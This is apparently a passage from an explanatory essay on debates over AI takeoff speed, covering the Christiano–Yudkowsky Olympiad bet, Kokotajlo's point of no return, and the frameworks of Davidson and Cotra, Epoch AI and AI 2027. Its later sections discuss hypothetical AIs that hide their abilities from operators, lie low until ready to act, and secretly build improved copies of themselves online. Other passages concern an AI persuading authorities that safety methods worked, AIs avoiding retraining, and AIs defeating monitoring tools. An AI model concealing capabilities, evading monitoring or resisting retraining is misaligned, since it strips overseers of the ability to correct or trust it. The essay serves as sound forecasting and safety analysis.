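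Christiano separated the two because a medal depends partly on luck. He expected geometry and certain kinds of equations to be easy for computers, and hard combinatorics to be very difficult because each problem tends to need its own trick. A former Olympiad medalist who had served on the jury of a similar contest agreed, writing that a specialized program might have scored 35 points in 2015 without coming close to solving problem 6.

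The rule about problem 3 proved useful in 2024, when a system from Google DeepMind reached the silver-medal standard. The system solved problem 6, an algebra problem, but neither of the two combinatorics problems. One of those was problem 3, so Christiano's rule did not count the solution to problem 6. The system was also too slow, taking up to three days on some problems, according to the discussion of *AI achieves silver medal standard*.

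Before the 2025 contest, Christiano explained how he would decide whether he had lost. He did so on Manifold's *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, a page where people bet play money on the outcome. He would accept a company's own grading if it was defensible, but he would give no partial credit. The company could not adjust its system after seeing the problems, and only the 2025 contest would count. Yudkowsky had once spoken of "the technical capability existing by end of 2025", which some traders took to allow later attempts on the same problems. Christiano said he would have given about 10% to a version that allowed attempts on the 2025 problems until the end of the year. Traders then put the chance of a gold medal at 45%.

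In July 2025, OpenAI said in an announcement reproduced by the programmer Simon Willison that an experimental language model had scored 35 of 42 points, "enough for gold". The cutoff that year was exactly 35, so five complete solutions were just enough. The model missed problem 6, a combinatorics problem that was the hardest under Christiano's rule. Google also reported a gold-medal result. Manifold marked the market as resolved on December 9, and a commenter on the original post reported that Christiano had confirmed the result.

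Yudkowsky won the bet on gold, but the result didn't contradict Christiano's lower estimate for the hardest problem. Christiano was wrong about how an AI would probably win gold. He had mostly worried that a traditional theorem prover would win by luck in an easy year, and had thought a language model very unlikely to solve hard combinatorics problems. Shortly before the result, he wrote that public progress in mathematics over four years had been near the 90th percentile of what he had expected.

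### What the gold medal was evidence for

Christiano had also written in advance that if he lost, he would raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to about 40%, and of a hard takeoff from 30% to perhaps 50%. Yudkowsky would get one bit of credit, meaning that someone who had trusted the two men equally would now trust Yudkowsky twice as much as Christiano. If no AI had won gold, Christiano would have gained only about an eighth of a bit, because both men had expected that outcome. A commenter thought a full bit was far too much for a question on which neither had spent much effort. Christiano largely agreed and moved the example about doubling the weight given to someone to a footnote.

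By his figures, gold had an 8% chance overall and would raise his probability of a hard takeoff from 30% to 50%. This implies that he gave gold about a 13% chance in worlds headed for a hard takeoff and about 6% in the others. He linked the two because he thought an early gold would suggest that engineering effort and social facts limit progress more than the steady scaling of models does.

However, he had said he would update in the same direction but by less if an AI won gold in only some of the years and could not solve the hardest problems. That is what happened, so by his own terms he should have ended up somewhere between 30% and 50%.

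There are good reasons to put it near the bottom of that range. In the same post, Christiano said the bet was weak evidence about whether progress is continuous in crowded fields, because theorem proving had attracted little investment. Theorem proving also had little commercial value, so the bet was weak evidence about investment before takeoff. Finally, progress toward gold came in steps. By early 2022, an OpenAI program had solved two Olympiad problems and many from easier contests. A system reached silver level in 2024, and gold followed a year later. This was faster than Christiano expected, but AI did not jump from useless to superhuman.

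The gold medal is much better evidence about the pace of progress before takeoff, and therefore about timelines, than about takeoff itself. Its date doesn't show that mathematics had a sudden threshold or that the same ability quickly made AI research many times faster, either of which could change a forecast of takeoff. The medal can still lower one's confidence in Christiano's judgment, and he granted that losing would suggest his error bars were too narrow, but both points apply to his forecasts in general.

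One of the first comments on the bet shows how easily the two kinds of evidence can diverge. It guessed that most people working in deep learning would side with Yudkowsky and go even higher than 16%. Christiano admitted that this made him uneasy, since he would have preferred Yudkowsky to hold the unusual view. A researcher who expected smooth scaling to reach human level by 2030 might well have given gold a 50% chance, while one who expected little until a sudden leap in 2060 might have given it 3%. The medal favors the first researcher, who believes in a slow takeoff, over the second by about seventeen to one.

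## Fast in capability, slow in the economy

A gold medal in mathematics shows what an AI can do, but Christiano's doubling criterion measures AI's effect on the economy, which may come years later. Two people who expect the same events can therefore disagree about whether to call the takeoff fast or slow. Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who later co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, thought the gap could be so wide that nobody should measure takeoff by economic output.

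### The point of no return

Kokotajlo argued in *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds* (2020) that forecasters should care most about the point of no return, when people lose most of their ability to reduce the risk from AI. That point could come long before any visible catastrophe, perhaps on the day a company deploys a badly designed system. World output would help predict it only if growth accelerated at about the same time. By acceleration he meant growth noticeably above its usual rate, say 9% a year or more.

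Advances in AI would cause both events, but perhaps not the same advances, and some take longer than others to have an effect. New abilities usually appear first in very expensive systems. An AI that costs a million dollars a day to run might guide a political faction to power, but AI can't speed up the whole economy until it is cheaper than the workers it replaces. Companies also have to design products, test them, build factories and displace established competitors. Seizing power can take less time, as when Cortés conquered Mexico in two years.

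An AI might not need to conquer anything. If the method meant to make it safe had failed, it could persuade the authorities that the method had worked and that the people asking for more safeguards were paranoid. Rival superpowers might also keep their best AI secret instead of selling it. Kokotajlo later added Yudkowsky's argument about regulation to his list of reasons.

Kokotajlo's historical example was European conquest. By 1700, European states dominated the oceans and ruled most of the Americas, but world growth did not really pick up until around 1850. Christiano had described his slow takeoff as like the Industrial Revolution, but 10 to 100 times faster. Kokotajlo accepted the comparison and concluded that something like the colonial conquests would happen before output accelerated.

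Matthew Barnett supported him with research on general-purpose technologies such as the steam engine and the computer, which can lower output at first because firms have to pay for restructuring. Christiano was not convinced. He expected growth to accelerate before the point of no return, because AI products would take much less time to develop than earlier products. That would let companies deploy a system and profit from it in the months or years before a much better one existed.

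A commenter also challenged the history, noting that the UK's population was already growing fast for the time between 1500 and 1700, at about 0.39% a year compared with 0.14% over the previous five centuries. In the commenter's modern equivalent, American output doubles in 15 years and then in another 7, and life becomes clearly crazy during the second doubling. The commenter found this unsurprising and wasn't sure any disagreement was left. Kokotajlo conceded that the Industrial Revolution supported his view less than he had thought, and that output in the most advanced country was a better measure than world output.

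A doubling in seven years means growth of about 10% a year, which is above Kokotajlo's threshold. So part of this dispute came from averaging the leading countries with places where little had changed. Kokotajlo still thought that output might not track control, even in the leading country.

As a replacement for the doubling criterion, he proposed calling a takeoff slower the more it met five conditions before the point of no return. Smaller failures would have taught people something, the AI systems would be varied, many people would be alarmed, several projects would be near the front, and the world would already have become strange. He described two futures that this definition and Christiano's would classify in opposite ways:

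- Profitable AI alarms everyone for years, but each product takes years to spread around the world. A deceptive AGI passes the point of no return before growth picks up, and growth then leaps from 3% a year to 300%. Kokotajlo would call this slow, while the doubling criterion makes it fast.
- A government takes over the country's major computing centers and trains a human-level AI that costs $10,000 for each hour of thought. The AI soon neutralizes its opponents but is too expensive to change the economy quickly, so output doubles over four years before it doubles in one. Kokotajlo would call this fast, while the doubling criterion makes it slow.

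Kokotajlo and Christiano could both be right about which definition is more useful, since they wanted it for different purposes. But they also disagreed about whether people will still be in control when growth reaches 9%, which is a question of fact. Kokotajlo thought the order of events was uncertain, and that this was reason enough not to use output as a stand-in for control.

### A decisive lead in a soft takeoff

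In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (2019), Kokotajlo gave at least a 30% chance that a soft takeoff would leave a single project able to take over the world. By "soft" he meant Christiano's accelerated Industrial Revolution. People often reasoned that if AI developed like the Industrial Revolution, with innovations spread over many projects, no project could get far enough ahead to take over. That conclusion is close to true by definition in Yudkowsky's vocabulary, because a takeoff in which one system outgrows everyone else counts as hard.

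He began with weapons. Iron-hulled steamships made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete by 1860, and he thought a great power with a 30-year lead could have defeated everyone else. If technology advanced 10 times as fast, a three-year lead would give the same advantage, and at 100 times as fast, a lead of about four months would. Technology companies often have leads in this range.

The usual objection was that such a project would have to out-innovate the rest of the world combined. Kokotajlo answered with a simple model in which every project can use all published innovations, plus its own secret ones. The project with the most secrets can therefore use the most innovations, even if its rivals together discover far more. He also doubted that spying would speed up as much as research. The Soviet Union had spies inside the Manhattan Project and still built its first bomb four years after the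 United States did.

A little over a year later, in his *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, Kokotajlo wrote, "My original argument was wrong." He had confused a lead measured in ideas with a lead measured in time. If two identical cars enter a highway ramp three seconds apart, the distance between them grows as they accelerate, but the second car is still three seconds behind. If the leading project makes only 10% of its new discoveries itself and gets the other 90% from public research, that research acts like a strong wind pushing both cars. The leader gains a little distance, but the follower needs much less time to cover it.

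Kokotajlo's own figures show how serious the mistake was. If everyone innovates ten times as fast, the lead needed for world domination falls from 30 years to 3. But if the leader has no more secrets than before, a three-year lead also shrinks to about four months. The leader still has only a tenth of the lead it needs, so the acceleration alone has not helped.

A reader of the review suggested that secrets might nonetheless become easier to keep, because leaks and theft depend on people and institutions that would speed up less than the technology. Kokotajlo agreed that this would matter but wasn't sure it would be enough. He still thought a decisive advantage was probably more likely than in the past.

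To Kokotajlo's surprise, Christiano agreed that a major nation could pull ahead and win a war easily, and doubted only that a smaller entity, such as a company, could do the same. Kokotajlo suspected that they had been talking past each other, since he had never imagined a company fighting the American government. He imagined it taking over the government through lobbying, activism and some trickery, probably after its own AIs had taken over the company. So they may have agreed about wars. The open question was whether a company with much better technology could take over a state from within, and that has little to do with how smooth progress is.

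### Can a takeoff be fast if the economy barely notices?

In June 2026, the technology investor Sarah Guo suggested that a fast takeoff would look less discontinuous in the economy if diffusion, the spread of a technology through ordinary use, were slow. Chris Painter of METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, replied that such a scenario would not be what "fast takeoff" means.

Each of them can cite a definition. Bostrom defines takeoff speed by elapsed time, so a takeoff can finish in days while the world's factories run as before, whereas a takeoff whose effects spread through the economy over decades can't be fast by Christiano's criterion. A commenter on *Heretical Thoughts on AI*, an essay by the economist Eli Dourado, tried to distinguish slow takeoffs with economic consequences from slow takeoffs without them. Someone replied that Christiano defines "slow" by its economic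 consequences, which leaves no room for the distinction.

Tom Davidson had already suggested better terms in *What a compute centric framework says about AI takeoff* (2023). Capabilities takeoff is how quickly AI's abilities improve around the arrival of AGI, and impact takeoff is how quickly AI's effects grow in some area, such as the economy. In these terms, Guo's remark means that a fast capabilities takeoff with a slow impact takeoff would look fairly smooth in economic statistics. That is hard to dispute, and Painter could accept it without changing his view of what "fast takeoff" should mean.

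But they might also disagree about whether the combination is possible. The system in Yudkowsky's hard takeoff, for instance, would not have to wait for customers. If the economy stayed normal for ten years after superintelligence arrived, something must have held it back. The obstacle might be physical, such as the time needed to run an experiment or build a chip factory, or institutional, such as licensing rules, contracts and the habits of large firms. A superintelligence might get around institutions by persuasion or force, but it could overcome physical delays only by finding faster methods.

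Chalmers's test could show whether Guo and Painter have this larger disagreement. One could ask them both whether robots will be building new kinds of factories two years after a laboratory has an AI that beats the best experts at every intellectual task. If they give the same answer, they disagree only about a phrase.

Davidson's 2023 model shows how much the two takeoffs might differ in length. He estimated that the capabilities takeoff, from AI that can do 20% of jobs to AI that can do all of them, would take three years. He counted a task once firms could profitably automate it with less than a year of work, even if none had done so. Actual use of AI would take about ten years to go from 20% of tasks to over 95%.

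Davidson's best guess was that the end point of the takeoff required 10,000 times as much effective compute as the starting point. Effective compute is computing power adjusted for improvements in algorithms. He expected the effective compute used to train the largest systems to grow at least fivefold a year, and perhaps a hundredfold. The takeoff would last nearly six years at the lower rate and two years at the higher one. He gave about a 15% chance that even a fully continuous takeoff would take less than a year. If AGI needed far less computing power than he expected, he put the chance at about 40%. In Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds*, Scott Alexander compared this kind of progress to the face of Mount Everest, which is continuous at every point but too steep to ski safely.

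The ten-year estimate applied only if AI was aligned, meaning it did what people wanted. If it wasn't, Davidson expected impact to grow faster than capability. Human caution and regulation would limit AI's effects until the AIs realized they could take power, and then those limits would suddenly disappear. So slow diffusion in Guo's sense depends on people still deciding how AI gets used.

Davidson also gave about a 15% chance that AI would add less than $3 trillion a year to the economy before it could disempower humanity. The remaining 85% chance of larger effects does not necessarily count against Kokotajlo, because $3 trillion was only about 3% of world output, roughly one ordinary year's growth. AI could add that much over several years without growth coming near 9%.

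### Three forecasts that begin with the same AGI

People who think they agree about when AGI will arrive may still disagree about how soon it will transform the world. Cotra (2026), in *Takeoff speeds rule everything around me*, observed that a decade earlier, people arguing about AI risk often disagreed over whether AGI was 20 years away or more than a century. By 2026, even many people who weren't very worried expected it within five or ten years. She suspected that they still thought a transformed world was far off, but now expected the long wait to come after AGI rather than before it.

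Cotra wanted to measure takeoff by something outside the AI, because "AGI" and "superintelligence" are both vague terms. She chose the speed of progress in physical technology. Her baseline is the average pace at which people have improved computer hardware, batteries, materials, industrial chemistry, robots and spacecraft over the past 20 years or so. Suppose that in 2028, AI becomes able to do all the intellectual work of the scientists and engineers in these fields. Her measure is how many years of progress, at the old human pace, the fields then make in each calendar year.

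If the answer is ten, the world of 2038 will have the technology that people working alone would have reached in 2128. If the answer is 1.2, it will have the technology of 2040. Cotra described three broad views:

- On the fast view, AI that can do all AI research improves itself until it is unimaginably superhuman, which takes months. Physical technology barely changes during that time. Then the AI produces centuries' worth of inventions in months, weeks or even days.
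- On the slow view, AI also improves AI at an ever faster rate, but only once machines can do the physical work too, including making the chips. Progress is more gradual, and people see physical signs of it before AI can fully replace scientists. The world still becomes unrecognizable within years.
- On the no-takeoff view, automated science makes research modestly faster, or merely stops it from slowing down.

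Three people who agree that AGI will arrive in 2028 might expect a transformed world in 2029, in the mid-2030s, or never. They might not realize how much they still disagree about its effects. One may think that AGI will add half a percentage point to annual growth, which would make the economy about 5% larger after a decade than it would otherwise be. Another may expect something like the arrival of an alien civilization.

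Cotra thought this number underlay many policy arguments. If technology advances 400 years in each calendar year, a country with a six-month lead in AI could be two centuries ahead in weapons. At 1.2 years per calendar year, the same lead would put it about seven months ahead. The number also affects the case for slowing AI down. On the faster views, a delay could give people a year or two to get used to the technology of 2100 before they face that of 2200.

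The two slower views can also come from a weak definition of AGI. Cotra noted that people who expect AGI within a year or two are especially likely to mean a milder kind, which makes them appear to believe in a longer takeoff. Suppose two forecasters both expect AI to do most office work in 2027, do all scientific work in 2032, and transform the world by 2034. If one calls the 2027 AI AGI and the other reserves the term for the 2032 AI, the first predicts a takeoff of seven years and the second predicts a takeoff of two. They would probably take opposite sides in an argument about takeoff speed, even though they expect the same events.

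Cotra has proposed a milestone whose definition is harder to loosen. In Asterisk's *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, she defined self-sufficient AI as AI that controls enough factories, mines, chip plants and robots to keep growing without any human labor. Such an AI could keep itself running even if a plague killed everyone. Anyone who predicts a date for this milestone must also make a claim about the physical world.

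In *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* (2026), the philosopher Dan Williams divided the forecast differently, listing imminent self-improvement, imminent superintelligence and imminent transformation as separate claims. Each claim includes a view about speed. Someone who holds Cotra's no-takeoff view could accept that AI will soon improve itself and still reject the claim about transformation.

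### How hard the inventions are

Cotra's yardstick makes the disagreement clear but doesn't settle it. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) discusses her prediction that AIs would develop molecular nanotechnology or near-light-speed spacecraft within a year or two. It calls very fast AI improvement plausible once AI automates its own research. But however clever the maker is, some inventions are harder to make than others, as a nuclear weapon is harder to make than an axe, and the paper says hardly anyone has studied how hard the predicted inventions would be.

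They suggested choosing one technology, stating what the AIs can do and how many there are, and estimating how long the work would take. The only public example they could think of was by Damon Binder, who designed a minimal solar power system that an economy with plenty of robot labor could build. He found that it could double in size in weeks. That claim is much more specific than a growth forecast, and engineers can check it.

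One objection is that nobody can predict what a superintelligence would do. Epoch AI responded by considering what a billion AIs could do if they were only as good as top human experts. If they could build nanotechnology in a few years, a billion smarter AIs could too. If not, people could at least argue about which further abilities would make it possible.

Another objection is that such studies never work. The writers replied that Konstantin Tsiolkovsky calculated in 1903 that liquid-fueled rockets could reach the speeds needed for space travel, 41 years before a rocket first reached space. They admitted that they had picked successful examples. Tsiolkovsky also showed only that such rockets were possible, while the argument about takeoff is over how many years it takes to build the technology.

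Epoch AI agreed with Kokotajlo that output can be a poor proxy for what people care about, though for a different reason. No one could tell from a hundredfold rise in world output whether AI could make a bioweapon or whether people had reached the stars. Measures of real output can also give strange results, and might show growth falling during full automation.

### AI 2027 and "AI as Normal Technology"

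The best-documented attempt to define the terms involved two groups who seemed to disagree about almost everything. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 by Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen, Scott Alexander and others, describes AIs that automate AI research and soon become superintelligent. Two weeks later, the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published an essay taking the opposite view, *AI as Normal Technology*, with the Knight First Amendment Institute. They counted electricity and the internet as normal technologies too, so "normal" did not mean minor. They expected transformative effects "on the timescale of decades", a phrase quoted in Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life*.

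Much of Narayanan and Kapoor's evidence is about how AI is used. One example is a tool for predicting sepsis that looked accurate when its makers tested it but missed two thirds of cases in real hospitals. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply from AI Futures Project, quotes this example. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they wrote that effects would be gradual even if capabilities kept advancing rapidly. They were therefore puzzled when people came round to their view out of disappointment with GPT-5, OpenAI's 2025 model. They also thought a breakthrough the next day should not make anyone more skeptical of that view.

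Narayanan and Kapoor felt Alexander's response to their essay mostly talked past them. Alexander thought the dispute depended on recursive self-improvement, which they had barely mentioned. In their view, the main obstacles to powerful AI lie outside the system, so an AI can't remove them by improving its own design. But they admitted that their thesis was more likely to be wrong if self-improvement happened, so Alexander's question deserved more attention than they had given it.

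The term "human ability" caused a clearer misunderstanding. Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. Alexander replied that nothing in evolution would have pushed human brains to the limit of forecasting skill. But Narayanan and Kapoor were comparing AI with teams of people using tools, including AI tools. If an AI beat unaided forecasters but only tied with well-equipped teams, both sides could claim to have been right.

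Narayanan and Kapoor had a similar dispute with people who said AI was spreading faster than any earlier technology. ChatGPT reached 100 million users in about two months. They called this deployment, and reserved "diffusion" for how much people use a technology and what they use it for. They pointed out that almost a year after ChatGPT first offered models that reason at length before answering, fewer than 1% of its users were using those models on any given day. Both figures can be correct, because the first counts people who tried a product and the second counts people who had adopted one of its abilities.

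In July 2025, members of both camps spent two days at a workshop looking for strong disagreements about the near future, and were surprised when they failed. The AI researcher Nicholas Carlini then brought Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen, Narayanan and Kapoor together to write a joint statement, Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (2025). It defines "strong AGI" as AI that can learn, adapt, work on its own and coordinate at least as well as top humans, and do virtually everything people can do, only faster and more cheaply. With that fixed, the five agreed on a good deal:

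- Until strong AGI exists, AI will be a normal technology. When it takes over one task, people will move to others, and some other step will limit the pace of research.
- If companies develop and deploy strong AGI within the next decade, the result will not be normal at all.
- AI will soon match or beat experts on most existing benchmarks, but in 2029 it may still be unreliable at everyday tasks such as booking a flight.
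- Strong AGI will probably not arrive before 2029, and AI will matter at least as much as the internet.
- Nobody has solved alignment, AI should not control critical systems, and rapid improvement in secret would be dangerous.

The agreement about the next decade is weaker than it looks. The statement defines strong AGI as better than people at moving to new tasks when AI takes over their old ones, so it could hardly have normal effects. The words "develop and deploy" also cover two different expectations. Kokotajlo and his colleagues expect the decisive progress to happen when AIs automate AI research. Narayanan and Kapoor think a system's generality depends partly on its surroundings, so no laboratory could build strong AGI just by making language models larger, and developers would need years of feedback from real use. Narayanan and Kapoor could therefore sign the sentence while expecting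 its condition not to be met.

| What remained in dispute | *AI 2027* authors | Narayanan and Kapoor |
|---|---|---|
| When strong AGI will arrive | More likely than not within a decade | Not soon, and too far off to plan for |
| What happens when AIs automate AI research | Progress accelerates dramatically | Outside limits, such as a lack of real-world data, may hold it back |
| What high benchmark scores mean | Some are important evidence that AI research will soon be automated | They say little about how easy real jobs are to automate |
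| When AI will be reliable at everyday tasks | Plausibly within five years, probably within ten | Probably much later |
| Whether other controls can make up for poor alignment | For weaker systems, but not for increasingly superhuman ones | Yes, and it doesn't seem especially hard |

Kokotajlo's median date for strong AGI was 2030, Larsen's was 2033 and Lifland's was 2035. Narayanan and Kapoor expected people to outperform the best AIs in many jobs for at least another 50 years.

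Cotra suspected that most skeptics thought automated science would change little. Narayanan and Kapoor do not quite fit that description, because they accept that strong AGI in wide use within a decade would mean their framework had failed. Under the statement's strict definition of AGI, their disagreement with Kokotajlo is mostly about timelines. If "AGI" meant only software that gets top scores on every benchmark, they could agree that it was coming soon, and the same disagreement would be about takeoff.

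Better definitions seem to help less with the disagreement between technologists and economists. Asterisk's *Why can’t technologists and economists agree on AI?* (2026) discusses a chart by the economist Tom Cunningham that compares forecasts of AI's economic impact from "AI Insiders" with those from "Economists and Institutionalists". The two groups have stayed far apart even when they had incentives to find common ground. The article suggests that the cause may be the beliefs they started with, rather than their beliefs about AI. When both groups forecast the growth of the same economy, different definitions of "takeoff" can't explain why their forecasts differ.

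## Whether gradual progress gives warning

People care whether AI progress is smooth largely because they hope smooth progress would give them warning and let them test weaker systems first. According to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, they wouldn't have to get everything right ahead of time in a slow takeoff.

Yudkowsky doubted that smooth progress would help much. In his commentary in Yudkowsky and Christiano, he granted that some step of the process is always continuous, but added that "the real world is allowed to do discontinuous things to you anyways". A system's design, computing power and test scores can all improve steadily while its effect on the world stays near zero and then becomes huge. One of his examples was DeepMind's AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. The first version foreshadowed the second, but only the second was good enough to start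 replacing other ways of finding those shapes. Two people can therefore agree that progress is continuous, one meaning the inputs and the other the effects, and still disagree about whether it is safe.

### The nuclear pile

Yudkowsky also used the first nuclear reactor as an example. It was a pile of uranium and graphite that Enrico Fermi's team built in a squash court at the University of Chicago in 1942. When a neutron splits a uranium atom, the atom releases more neutrons, which may split other atoms. The multiplication factor, k, is the average number of neutrons in each generation for every neutron in the previous generation. After n generations, the number of neutrons has been multiplied by kⁿ.

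In a nuclear pile, k is the average number of neutrons that each neutron produces in the next generation. Over 10,000 generations, a population of neutrons shrinks to about 0.00005 of its size if k is 0.999 and grows about 22,000-fold if k is 1.001. A 0.2% difference in k therefore changes the result by a factor of nearly 500 million. Yudkowsky wrote that somebody had built an almost critical pile one hour before the first critical one.

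But a pile does give warning as it nears criticality. Suppose a source adds 100 neutrons in every generation, and each neutron produces an average of k neutrons in the next. If k is below 1, the population settles at 100/(1 − k), which is 1,000 when k is 0.9, 10,000 when it is 0.99 and 100,000 when it is 0.999. A graph of one divided by the neutron count falls in a straight line to zero as k approaches 1. Fermi's team counted neutrons as they added layers, and knew in advance roughly which layer would make the pile critical. They knew what to plot because they had a theory of chain reactions, whereas AI developers have no such theory for working out which test score matters.

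The example also depends on how long a generation lasts. At a multiplication factor of 1.001, the population doubles every 693 generations. That takes a minute or two in a nuclear pile, but it would take 58 years if each generation of AI improvement were a month-long training run. A feedback loop barely past its threshold is dangerous only if each cycle is very quick or the next design change pushes the factor well above 1.

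### Weaker versions first

Christiano expected AI's usefulness to rise fairly steadily because companies want useful AI and will build, sell and study weaker versions along the way. He also expected slow self-improvers to come before quick ones. In terms of the pile, this means that somebody who raises k step by step will reach 1.001 before 1.1, where the neutron population doubles about every seven generations. Between those values, there is a range in which the reaction grows but the operators can still stop it.

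Yudkowsky replied with a story in which every system has a close predecessor. A laboratory uses an AI to help with a dozen experiments on smaller AIs. The next version works on itself, and the excited staff give it ten times as much computing power. The result is more deeply general, realizes it must hide its abilities from people, and secretly builds a better version of itself elsewhere on the internet. Yudkowsky stressed that this was only one possibility. The story illustrates his point that a predecessor can be nearly complete and still have much less impact. But one possible exception doesn't refute Christiano's claim about what usually happens in a crowded field.

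A reader of these debates suggested a case where Christiano's rule might fail. The major diseases of aging may share a cause, so fixing it would treat all of them at once, and the maximum lifespan of laboratory mice might suddenly jump. The reader thought intelligence could have a similar common core. If so, years of steady work on separate abilities would be little help in predicting when somebody will find the core.

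### Chimpanzees, gliders and hidden plans

Yudkowsky's oldest example compares humans with chimpanzees. Chimpanzees have nearly all the brain machinery that let humans reach the Moon, but they can't make even a tenth of the progress toward getting there. Christiano thought this was because evolution had not selected chimpanzees for usefulness. The traits that evolution selects for change smoothly, but other traits can change abruptly. Scott Alexander compared this to a company that keeps improving its products but has forgotten to set up a sales department, so its sales jump when it finally creates one.

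Christiano added that if this explanation accounts for the gap, the gap can't be strong evidence that intelligence is unlike other technologies. For example, someone who would have given the explanation a 25% chance beforehand can multiply the odds that intelligence is a special case by at most four.

Yudkowsky called this an argument from ignorance, because its only claim was that things might go differently when people are in charge. He argued that since evolution adds a few genes at a time, some small change to an ape's brain must have opened up many abilities at once. Selection for chipping handaxes and outwitting other humans produced a brain that could also build a nuclear plant. He granted that the curve should look somewhat different when engineers aim for generality, and that GPT-3 was already general in a shallow way.

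His argument makes a sharp rise in generality more believable, but it is weaker evidence about whether there would be warning. People with modern brains lived for roughly 200,000 years before they built a nuclear reactor, because they first had to accumulate the knowledge. An AI trained on human writing would start with that knowledge, so it might not face the same delay.

Yudkowsky said the Wright brothers built prototypes before their Flyer, but none "that flew but 80% slower". This is true, since the earlier machines were gliders and kites with no engine. But the brothers learned to steer and balance on the gliders, and loss of control had killed earlier pilots. So they learned much of what they needed to survive in the Flyer from machines that could not do what it did.

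The example of concealment is harder to answer. Yudkowsky imagined an AI that can hide 95% of the meaning of its actions from its operators. It does nothing suspicious, because it would get caught. Perhaps two hours later, an improved version is confident of hiding everything, and acts. A small gain in its skill at hiding has completely changed its behavior. In a similar example from Alexander, an AI has an IQ of 200 that doubles every six months, and it needs an IQ of 800 to build a weapon that would destroy humanity, so it should lie low for a year. Meanwhile, even its operators' measurements would understate its skill.

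This works only if the AI judges correctly when it is ready. Less capable AIs with similar aims should sometimes misjudge, try something too early and get caught. Yudkowsky replied that an AI that only partly understands its situation would avoid some behavior its operators dislike, and they would take this as a sign that it is well behaved. If they did become alarmed and stop, he expected somebody else to carry on.

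### What older technologies can show

In December 2021, Yudkowsky, Christiano and several other researchers discussed whether the history of technology could settle these disagreements. They had AI Impacts' survey of 38 technological trends, which found ten large, well-documented jumps. AI Impacts had looked for trends that seemed likely to contain jumps, so ten out of 38 is not the rate for technology in general.

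Some of the jumps had little practical effect. The Paris Gun, which Germany used in the First World War, fired shells more than 40 kilometers high, about six times the previous record for a human-made object. It frightened people but had little military success. Other jumps came from crossing a threshold. The record time for crossing the Atlantic fell abruptly in 1919, when an aircraft first flew across without stopping. Planes were already much faster than ships and had only lacked the range. Anyone who followed how far planes could fly had reason to expect the drop.

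Nuño Sempere, who commented on the discussion, estimated that about 24% of technologies show a discontinuity. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher who took part in the discussion, thought the figure for AI should be much lower, perhaps 5%. He reasoned that AI had been a field for 60 years, so researchers might already have made the easiest discoveries, and that a jump near human level is a more specific prediction than a jump at some point in a technology's history.

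Bensinger, who objected to drawing lessons about AI from ships and bridges, said that to predict the first explosive able to destroy a city, he would have studied the physics of possible explosives and paid little attention to the first steam engine. Shah answered that nuclear weapons relied on entirely new physics, which would have been a reason to expect a jump even before anyone had done the calculations. He saw nothing comparable in AI. He suspected that Yudkowsky thought general intelligence was a different kind of thing from what neural networks do, which would be a similar reason to expect a jump. Shah was unconvinced, and considered this close to the main disagreement.

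Neither 24% nor 5% is an estimate of the chance that people will get no warning. The power of explosives jumped in 1945, but physicists had warned President Roosevelt about atomic bombs in 1939. They based that warning on theory, since no weaker atomic bomb had ever gone off. Christiano hopes for a different kind of warning, in which people learn from weaker AIs, and that hope was the main issue when the argument resumed in 2025.

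### Did the book need a sudden takeoff?

In September 2025, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Soares is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky founded. The book argues that a superintelligence built with anything like present methods would kill everyone, and that governments should stop its development. One of its central claims is that humanity will get only one chance to make a superintelligence safe.

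Clara Collier, in *More Was Possible* (2025), a review in the magazine Asterisk, objected that this claim needed a fast takeoff, which the book hardly mentions. She argued that continuous progress, even if fairly quick, would give people more than one chance. Yudkowsky told her that his arguments did not depend on a fast takeoff. She disagreed, because without "some radical discontinuity" she found it very hard to believe either that doom was certain or that every attempt to prevent it would fail.

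MacAskill made a similar criticism in a review that *What the discontinuity is, if not FOOM?* (2025) quotes at length. He thought the book went straight from current models to strong superintelligence and skipped the most important period, when people could use large amounts of AI labor to help make the next generation of AI safe and would learn much more about what the first superintelligent systems will be like. He did not expect this period to be long. He thought AI might go from automating AI research to true superintelligence in months or years.

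Max Harms, a MIRI researcher, replied to Collier in *Contra Collier on IABIED* (2025). He thought an intelligence explosion was fairly likely, but said the argument in Yudkowsky and Soares's book (IABIED) didn't rely on one. They had deliberately written a story in which the AI, Sable, can't improve itself much until after it has taken over. Like AI Impacts, Harms noted that an intelligence explosion can be continuous, and he cited *AI 2027*, whose forecasters arrived at one by extending current trends.

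Collier then said she had tried to distinguish FOOM, intelligence explosion, fast takeoff and radical discontinuity in her drafts, but had ended up using the most extreme version, which she agreed was inaccurate. She still thought the book's argument depended on a radical break between the first AGI and earlier systems. She wrote that Sable "quite literally wakes up overnight" with a new ability and desire to escape.

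Collier's readers disagreed about whether this description was fair. In the story, the company uses a new method to run many copies of Sable's reasoning in parallel for sixteen hours. One reader quoted the book's statement that Sable's thoughts were not really unprecedented, because developers had noticed as early as 2024 that AIs were thinking about how to avoid retraining. This reader also compared Sable's technical advances to those between successive GPT models. Another thought a corrected version of Collier's objection still held, because Sable develops a new way of thinking that both makes it more capable and defeats its makers' monitoring tools.

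In *I enjoyed most of IABIED* (2025), Buck Shlegeris, who runs the AI safety group Redwood Research, wrote that a real company, unlike the one in the story, would probably increase the amount of parallel reasoning in steps. But he thought that if the company was as careless as he expected, things probably still wouldn't have gone very well. So although the story contains a jump, even one of the book's critics didn't think the danger depended on it.

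Shlegeris's main criticism was that the book's argument skips a step. The book argues that a superintelligence built with today's methods, in a world like today's, would kill everyone. It follows that everyone will die only if the world still looks much like today's when superintelligence arrives, or if the differences don't matter. Shlegeris had once believed the first. He thought Yudkowsky and Soares were relying on the second, but the book barely defends it.

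### The dragon that grows for ten years

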